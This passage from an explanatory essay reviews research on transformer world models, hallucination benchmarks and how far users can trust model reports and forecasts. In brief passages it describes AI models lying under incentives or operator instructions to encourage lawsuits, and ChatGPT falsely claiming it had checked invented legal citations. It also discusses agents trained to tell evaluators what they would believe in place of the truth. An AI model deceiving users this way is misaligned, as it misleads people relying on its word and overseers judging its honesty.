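The network predicted the forces poorly. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

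Transformers can learn the law under other conditions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of its codes explained about 86% of the variation in true position, so the network couldn't measure distance accurately enough to compute a force that depends on it.

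The team switched to continuous coordinates, added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the network could use. With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did. With a very short one, it developed a representation of Newton's forces. Both methods can predict an orbit, so a researcher could not tell from the predictions alone which one a network had learned.

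### A good map and a lost driver

The opposite mistake is to conclude from bad predictions that a system has no world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. But a map reconstructed from their routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist, and their performance broke down when they were forced to take detours.

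The researchers use a variant of Connect 4 to explain why a high rate of legal moves proves little. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test checks whether the neural network allows the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same intersection.

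Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later examined the inside of one of these networks, trained on random routes, and found an accurate map. They could read almost every intersection from its activations. When they inserted the network's code for one intersection and then supplied a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of the streets tested, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

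The network also used this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of its position to an intersection beside the destination, it chose the move that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

The network was weak at tracking its position. It stores 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their codes overlap. When a journey is already long but still far from the destination, which is very rare in the training data, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the code for a different one can override it. The network may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but impossible at the current one. This interference caused most of the illegal moves, which occurred on 8.5% of journeys in the test used to reconstruct the map and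 on 25.6% of journeys with forced detours. Strengthening the correct position signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

The test with two routes to the same place had also suggested the wrong cause. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network had correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, but it made errors later, on difficult journeys onward from there.

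The network also needed a signal for the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely completed long journeys. A wrong turn could therefore come from an error in the network's map, its record of its position or its direction signal, and the turn alone isn't enough to tell which.

This is much like the WikiProfile result, in which models had stored most of the facts they failed to recall. For the same reason, the orbit network's poor force predictions don't by themselves prove that it contained nothing useful, but Liu and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that its representation of space was poor.

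### One definition for every false claim

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that all hallucinations are failures of world modelling. It starts with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies factual questions would call it correct.

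The group argues that every such verdict depends on three choices:

- The reference world is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database, the state of a game or the real world.
- The view is the part of that world that the model can see.
- The conflict policy determines which source prevails when sources disagree.

Given these choices, each claim in a model's output is true, false or unknown. The output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes case, the two researchers disagree because one uses the passage as the reference world and the other uses the real world.

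The same scheme covers agents. Suppose an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports that it is clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button. If it identifies the buttons correctly but chooses the wrong one, the group calls that a planning error.

Stating these choices clears up some disputes. The chatbot's claim that Joe Biden won a second term is false if the reference world is the real world in December 2024, but if the reference world is the training data, its truth is unknown and it is therefore not a hallucination. The Tokyo date is false under either choice. So the framework can distinguish a recall error from a prediction error, but only if the tester checks each claim against both reference worlds and compares the results.

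The definition of hallucination works less well for lies. The group says that hallucinations are errors that come from incorrect beliefs, and excludes cases in which incentives lead a model to sound more certain than it is. But the formal definition depends only on whether a claim is false, so the shop's chatbot counts as hallucinating when it lies about the phone. The paper even allows that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could hallucinate by making overconfident statements. Classifying an error as a hallucination therefore doesn't show that the model's internal picture is wrong.

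Forecasts are also hard to check against a reference world. The paper excludes vague claims such as "X is likely" but includes precise ones such as "X is 70% likely". One outcome can't prove a 70% forecast false, so the reference world would have to contain the true probability. That is possible for a dice game but not for an election. Claims about the effects of actions also require rules for working out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The rules of chess determine what would follow from an unplayed move, but nobody has equivalent rules for the effects of free bus fares.

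The group's reply to Kalai and colleagues is more persuasive. If a well-calibrated agent fails to notice a form's "Submit" button, it will say that it isn't sure how to complete the form. This avoids a false statement, but the form remains unsent.

### HalluWorld's results by type of question

Games and computer systems suit the definition because a program can check whether every claim is true. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from three such worlds, with 839 questions about small grids with rooms, doors, fires and floods, 350 about chess positions, and 529 about records of software work in a Linux terminal. The table gives the share of wrong answers for two models that could reason before answering.

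| Type of question | GPT-5.5: grid | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: terminal | Claude Opus 4.6: grid | Claude Opus 4.6: chess | Claude Opus 4.6: terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: what is there now | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Memory: what was there earlier | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Causal: what leads to what | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
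| Uncertainty: whether anyone could tell | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% | 3.4% | not tested | 39.4% |
| Compound: several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |

The causal questions, which come closest to predicting the effects of actions, were the hardest type for both models in the grids. In one level, the Flood Room, models have to predict which tiles will still be passable at a later time. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on it, but OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time. In another level that combines flood and fire with misleading notices, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 56.1% of the time.

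On one causal level, Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers more often with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than without one (28.4%). The researchers suspect that written rules can disrupt the model's reasoning from its observations.

"Causal" covers different tasks in the three worlds, which helps explain the large differences in that row. The chess questions are about the position after one or two hypothetical moves. The terminal questions are mostly about what caused something that has already happened, and the answer is in the record. GPT-5.5's 0.9% on the terminal questions is a good result for reading evidence, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what a command will do.

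Liu and colleagues also questioned models as the models moved through the grids, and compared their answers with those of models that had only read a record of the same moves. Acting often helped reasoning models, by up to 13.2 percentage points, particularly on questions about causality and uncertainty. But it could also increase errors on memory questions and over long sequences. A test in which a model only reads about a situation may therefore underestimate how well an agent can predict the effect of its next step, and overestimate how well it remembers its earlier steps.

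The benchmark's designers conclude that different hallucinations come from distinct kinds of failure rather than a single weakness. Uneven scores across question types are only weak evidence for this, because one type may simply be harder than another. Checking whether the same models do badly on each type is more informative. Across the 15 model settings tested on the grids, the rank correlation is about 0.7 between perceptual and memory errors and about 0.5 between memory and causal errors. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, made over four times as many memory errors as GPT-5.5 but slightly fewer causal ones. Avoiding memory errors and avoiding causal errors seem to be partly separate abilities, although 15 settings are too few to be sure, and several are versions of the same model.

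Reasoning before answering also affected perceptual and causal questions differently in some tests. In the grids, it reduced Sonnet 4.6's perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%, and Opus 4.6 followed the same pattern. In chess, it reduced both types of error for GPT-5.4-mini, perceptual errors from 49.3% to 7.3% and causal errors from 52.0% to 13.0%. The grid results would fit separate mechanisms for the two types of error, but the chess results don't show the same split.

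None of this compares recall errors with prediction errors. HalluWorld's "memory" questions concern things shown earlier in the prompt, so a model could answer them without having stored any facts about the world in training. In the chess version, the model sees a long list of moves without a board and must track the position, which is closer to working something out than to remembering it.

### Errors that rephrasing can correct

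The taxonomy that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026 separates errors that the unified definition groups together. It calls an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question produces the right answer, and a confabulation if no rewording does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" although they know that it was Noah.

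The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from two trivia sets, with up to 30 rewordings of each question and under different instructions and settings. About ten rewordings were enough for stable labels. With that many, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% persisted through every rewording, and 2% were on questions where the model expressed doubt at least once. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the persistent errors fell to 4%, the share with expressed doubt rose to 32%, and the semantic illusions barely changed, at 64%.

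So for most of the persistent errors, the models would sometimes withhold the wrong answer if a prompt allowed it. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that ordinary questions encourage guessing. Repair methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only about 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

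In WikiProfile's terms, a semantic illusion looks like a recall failure. A persistent error may be an encoding failure, a recall failure that is harder to correct, or a prediction error. The taxonomy is useful for separating encoding failures from recall failures, but it doesn't separate either from prediction errors.

Its test would also give misleading results on forecasts. Suppose the model that says "yes" to the governor's re-election 60% of the time does so again, and the governor loses. If ten rewordings produce independent answers, the chance that at least one is "no" is

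1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.994

Under the test, the original "yes" would almost certainly count as a semantic illusion, which would imply that the model had access to the result when it had only been unsure. A model is much less likely to guess a name or date correctly in a trivia question than to guess a yes-or-no answer. To use the method on yes-or-no forecasts, researchers would have to show that some rewordings produce the right answer more often than the model's uncertainty would explain.

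### A common name

Under the unified definition, any false claim contradicts some account of the world. When two benchmarks disagree, their designers can use the definition to check whether they meant the same world. But the definition isn't evidence that false claims share a mechanism, because it would classify them the same way even if each had a completely different cause. A remedy that worked equally well on different kinds of error would be better evidence, but the remedies Kim and colleagues tested didn't work equally well even within trivia, and HalluWorld's results on reasoning are mixed.

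"Inaccurate world modelling" can refer to more than one fault, even in one small network. An illegal turn in Manhattan implies a street that isn't there, so it counts as a hallucination under the definition. But the taxi network's map was sound, and most of its illegal turns could be prevented by strengthening its representation of its current location. The orbit network needed a better representation of space and a shorter history. An engineer who knew only that each network had an inaccurate world model would not know which repair to make.

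## How much to trust what a model reports and what it predicts

Most people who use a model can't fix it, so they can only decide how much to believe it. Philosophers study the same decision about human speakers. They call the subject testimony, and it covers everything a hearer believes on someone else's word, from evidence in court to a student mentioning that they come from Vermont.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker holds that a trustworthy speaker must be sincere, saying what they believe, and competent, having beliefs on the subject that tend to be true. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) applies that standard to language models. A lie is a failure of sincerity, while recall errors and most prediction errors are failures of competence. Recall and prediction require different kinds of competence, since a person with an excellent memory can still be a poor judge of what will happen next.

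Philosophers also disagree about how much evidence of reliability a hearer needs. According to *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, while non-reductionists let a hearer believe any speaker unless there is reason not to. Thomas Reid defended this default trust by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. His defense is much weaker for a model trained on tests that reward guessing, so the reductionist standard is safer. Local reductionists require evidence of reliability on each subject, since a friend may be reliable about music and unreliable about politics.

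### Speaker or instrument

Some philosophers deny that a model can testify at all. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something means accepting responsibility for it, and nobody can hold a machine responsible. They compare a model to a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The squawk may be a reliable sign of something red, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything. On this view, a model's output gives people a reason to believe something only when a person vouches for it.

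*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) describes other theories of testimony that exclude machines. Jennifer Lackey reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions and motives. Sanford Goldberg says testimony requires a speaker whom others can judge as rational and responsible, and notes that people blame the programmer for a computer's false output. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements of train times "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can have good grounds for believing them.

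On the other side, Billy Wheeler argues that some robots can testify because people can trust them as sources of knowledge, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) bases its argument on the observation that people engage with an AI system's statements much as they would with a speaker's, whereas they check whether a thermometer is calibrated, never whether it is honest. Freiman takes a middle position, proposing a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces with no person directly involved and that seem to the listener like a human's.

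The two sides would judge a statement about the future differently. Suppose passengers hear an announcement that a train will arrive at 9.40. If the announcement is an instrument reading, they need to know only how often trains arrive at the announced time. If it is testimony, the speaker is responsible for the judgement behind it, so a stationmaster who ignored the latest signals was careless even if the train came on time, while one who checked them did nothing wrong if a tree then fell on the line.

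Sparrow and Flenady do not rule out trusting forecasting models. They accept that a person with a record of sound judgement can vouch for a machine after seeing it prove reliable over time, even without a complete explanation of how it works.

Users of a language model have to consider its sincerity as well as its calibration, however philosophers classify its output, because MASK showed that a model's answer can change with an incentive. Checking calibration is enough for a thermometer because its reading doesn't depend on what temperature anyone wants.

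A tester can check for belief in the working sense that honesty tests use, although Magnus objects that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense and therefore can't be sincere. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models state are a fairly good measure of the single degree of belief that best explains their other answers, especially in the most capable models. A weaker model may give an event a 60% chance and then refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds, even though that bet is worth taking at any chance above a third. So when nothing rewards a distorted forecast, a capable model's forecast is probably sincere, and the greater worry is how well the model can forecast.

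### A report that the user can look up

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit without listing any damage. The tenant asks a model whether the local appeal court has ever ordered a landlord to return a deposit for that reason, and the model says it has. Beforehand, the tenant had put the chance of such a ruling at 30%. On questions like this, the model asserts that a ruling exists 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

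(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.77

The model's answer raises the chance that a ruling exists from 30% to 77%. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often the model asserts a ruling when one exists than when none does, here 8 times as often. If the model asserted a ruling in 30% of cases where none existed, the same answer would raise the chance only to 53%.

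Dishonesty weakens the evidence in the same way. Suppose a company that sells legal services runs the model and has told it to encourage lawsuits. The model then says there is a ruling 90% of the time when one exists and 50% of the time when none does, so that answer raises the chance of a ruling to only 44%. A tenant who doesn't know about the instruction will still think the chance is 77%.

An answer of "I don't know" can also be evidence. It should lower the 30% chance that there is a ruling if the model gives that answer more often when there is none, but not if it gives it equally often either way.

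The tenant doesn't have to rely on the 77% estimate, because an hour's search of a legal database can show whether the court's records contain the ruling. The estimate is still useful for deciding which of a model's many claims to look up first.

### A forecast that the user can only correct

The tenant then asks about the chance of winning in court, and the model's estimate is 90%. The tenant can't look up the result in any database, and will learn it only after the trial, or never if the two sides settle.

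A record of past forecasts can still help. Suppose the same version of the model has made 200 earlier forecasts of about 90% in similar cases, and 140 of them came true. The tenant should then replace 90% with the observed frequency, 140/200 or 70%, just as a conversion table would for EF-8B's news forecasts. If winning would bring the tenant $500 and losing would cost $1,500, the correction changes the decision:

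- at 90%, suing is worth 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 1,500 = $300 on average
- at 70%, it is worth 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,500 = −$100

The tenant needs a 75% chance to break even. With 200 past forecasts, the true frequency probably lies between 63% and 76%, so the case against suing is fairly strong. With only 20 forecasts, of which 14 came true, the true frequency could be from about 48% to 85%, and the record wouldn't be enough to decide whether to sue.

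Such a record can also mislead because it contains only cases that reached a judgment. If landlords settle whenever the tenant's claim is strong, the remaining cases are harder than average and the 70% is too low for a typical tenant.

Magnus raises a more general objection, that no single figure can describe a chatbot's reliability, because it varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and developers keep changing the system. When a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, its developer may have fixed only that answer. This makes the 80% and 10% in the first calculation very hard to know. The problem matters more for forecasts, because the tenant can look up a ruling without knowing how reliable the model is, while a forecast has little to support it besides the model's reliability. The record used to judge a forecast therefore has to come from the same version of the model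 and the same kind of question.

A nonexistent ruling should also lower the tenant's trust in the model more than a lost case does. If the ruling doesn't exist, the model has definitely made an error, and the tenant should look up its other citations before using them. A loss is weaker evidence. Suppose the tenant had no record of the model's past forecasts and thought it equally likely that its 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time or only 70% of the time. A loss is three times as likely if the rate is 70%, so it raises the chance that the model is overconfident from 50% to 75%. A win lowers that chance only to 44%.

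A model's inventing a court ruling is also poor evidence about how well it forecasts cases, and vice versa, so a careful user would keep separate records of its memory errors and its wrong forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) gives some support for this. The study tested models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after the knowledge cutoff, obscure facts and details missing from a document. Across the 14 models in the main analysis, those that hedged or declined to answer more often were not reliably the ones whose confidence matched their accuracy when they did answer.

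Fourteen models are too few to establish that caution and calibration are independent. The measure of caution is also rather strict. It counts every unqualified answer against the model, even correct ones, so a model that knew all the obscure facts and stated them plainly would get no credit for caution on those questions. A model can also score well on events after its cutoff by declining to answer, so a high score there is little evidence of how well it would forecast those events.

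### Why three models are not three witnesses

The tenant might ask two more models about the ruling and find that both confirm it. If the three models made their mistakes independently, each assertion would multiply the odds by 8. The odds would go from 3:7 to

3 × 8³ : 7 = 1,536 : 7

and the chance that the ruling exists would be 99.5%.

But the models have probably learned from many of the same web pages. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the same problem with people. Carol says that Alice is a liar and Bob says that Alice is a cheat, but both are relying on Eve, so the two accusations have only one source. Similarly, if a widely copied blog post described a ruling that never happened, all three models might repeat it.

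Suppose half of each model's false assertions come from shared sources of this kind. When there is no ruling, the three models will then assert one together about 5% of the time. They will hardly ever do so through three separate mistakes. When there is a ruling, assume that they still recall it independently, so that all three assert it 0.8³ or 51.2% of the time. The chance that the ruling exists is then

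(0.30 × 0.512) / (0.30 × 0.512 + 0.70 × 0.050) = 0.81

The two extra models raised the chance from 77% to 81%, which is hardly worth the trouble. A single search of the court's records would help far more.

Forecasts have the same problem, since averaging three models' probabilities doesn't remove a mistake that all three took from the same news coverage. Past errors can show how independent two models are. If each is wrong on 10% of questions and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model's agreement adds little. Disagreement is often more useful, because when two models contradict each other about a ruling, at least one must be wrong.

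### Advice that rests on a precedent

Advice often combines a memory with a prediction. The model might tell the tenant to sue, saying that the appeal court ruled for a tenant in the same position in 2015 and that this makes the chance of winning 90%. This advice contains several claims, and the tenant can check each in a different way.

| Claim | Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The court made this ruling in 2015 | Recall error or invention | Search the court's records |
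| The ruling says what the model says it does | Recall error | Read the ruling |
| It applies to this tenant | Poor reasoning, or a later ruling the model missed | Ask a lawyer; search for later cases |
| The tenant has a 90% chance of winning | Prediction error | Use the record of past forecasts |

In 2023 an American judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. As Magnus recounts, one of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Asking a model to confirm its own citation does not replace searching for the source.

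The fine also fits Sparrow and Flenady's account, because the judge held responsible the people who had vouched for the output. Sparrow and Flenady would treat "the chatbot said so" as an excuse for the lawyers' mistake, not as a reason to believe the citations.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) gives a reason to check a model's citations especially carefully. It argues that a model learns from what people have reported but lacks the standing of a witness, and it predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than its sources or exact wording. If so, a model could write a sound legal argument but cite the wrong case.

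Checking the ruling also improves the forecast. Suppose that tenants with a real ruling behind them win 80% of such cases and those relying on an invented one win 40%. Before searching the records, the tenant's chance of winning is

0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.40 = 0.71

This is close to the 70% in the record of past forecasts, as expected if those forecasts also rested on rulings that nobody had looked up. In that case, the 70% already accounts for invented rulings, and reducing it again would count them twice. If the search finds the ruling, the chance rises to 80% and suing is worthwhile. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 40%, and the tenant should probably drop the case.

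One objection to splitting advice in this way is that the cited precedent may not have produced the recommendation, since a model's written reasoning can leave out an influence on its forecast, as EF-8B's sometimes seemed to. The tenant can test for this by opening a new conversation, telling the model that no such ruling exists and asking for the forecast again. If the forecast is still 90%, either the precedent made no difference or the model did not use the correction. In both cases, confirming that the ruling exists would be a poor reason to trust the forecast.

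### When an honest model is also right

The tenant can look up a ruling, but developers also want models to answer truthfully about things that nobody can look up. Research on this problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, aims to train a system to report what it believes, even about facts hidden from its trainers. Friedl and colleagues proved in 2026 that training on feedback about a system's behaviour can't guarantee this.

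They describe the world as a set of variables that cause one another. The system, which they call an agent, observes some of these variables and has to state the value of another. In their example, a weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine either, so they can't directly reward the agent for a correct answer.

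One of their theorems gives conditions under which an honest agent is always truthful. The agent has to be capable enough to choose nearly the best answers however its circumstances change. For example, if it learns that the wind gauge has jammed, it should stop relying on the gauge's readings. It also has to be in a position to guess correctly, which means that its observations always make one value the most likely and that this value is almost always the true one. That sounds like a modest requirement, but Friedl and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to

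Pr(Y = y | observations) = 1

where the probability comes from the true model of the world. The observations must therefore settle the answer. Given that, the rest of the proof is short. As an agent becomes more capable, its own probabilities approach the true ones. Once they are off by less than one half, it gives the true value a probability above 50%, so its best guess is true.

A ruling that the agent has read about can meet this condition, but a trial next spring can't. If an honest agent gets the ruling wrong, the fault lies in its capability, as when a model has stored a fact but can't recall it. If everything observable today gives the tenant a 70% chance of winning the trial, even a perfectly honest and capable agent that answers "you will win" will be wrong three times in ten. A less capable agent may sincerely believe the chance is 90%. Honesty training would not correct that belief,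 so the tenant would still need the record of past forecasts.

Training for honesty is difficult. Rewarding true answers encourages an agent to state its best guess, even when the guess is wrong, but someone has to decide which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues consider an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and rewards an agent for agreeing with those labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, a fully capable agent will repeat them, and so say things it doesn't believe.

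The problem remains even when every training label is correct. An agent that reports whether the code works and an agent that reports what the engineer would think earn the same reward on every training example. They give different answers only later, when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either one.

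This doesn't show that honest agents are impossible or even unusual. A real training method may favour one of the two agents, perhaps because honest reporting is simpler to learn than imitating an engineer, but developers would have to show that their method does. The result doesn't cover methods that also use an agent's internal activations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a direction for further work.

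The proofs also rest on assumptions that may not hold when a model gives ordinary advice. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The theorem about truthful agents also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't influence the events that determine its reward. But a tenant who hears "90%" may be more likely to sue than one who hears "20%", so the answer can affect whether there is a trial.

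Forecasts do have one advantage in training. Once a trial ends, developers can use the court's decision as the label instead of an engineer's opinion. They can reward accurate probabilities with a scoring rule such as the Brier score. But Friedl and colleagues point out that scoring rules encourage honesty only while answers are being scored, which isn't when users need it. Some questions also never get a result, such as whether a tenant who went to trial would have done better to settle. An agent trained on court decisions might answer that question with its own best guess or with whatever a human evaluator would find convincing, and its record on finished trials could be the same either way.
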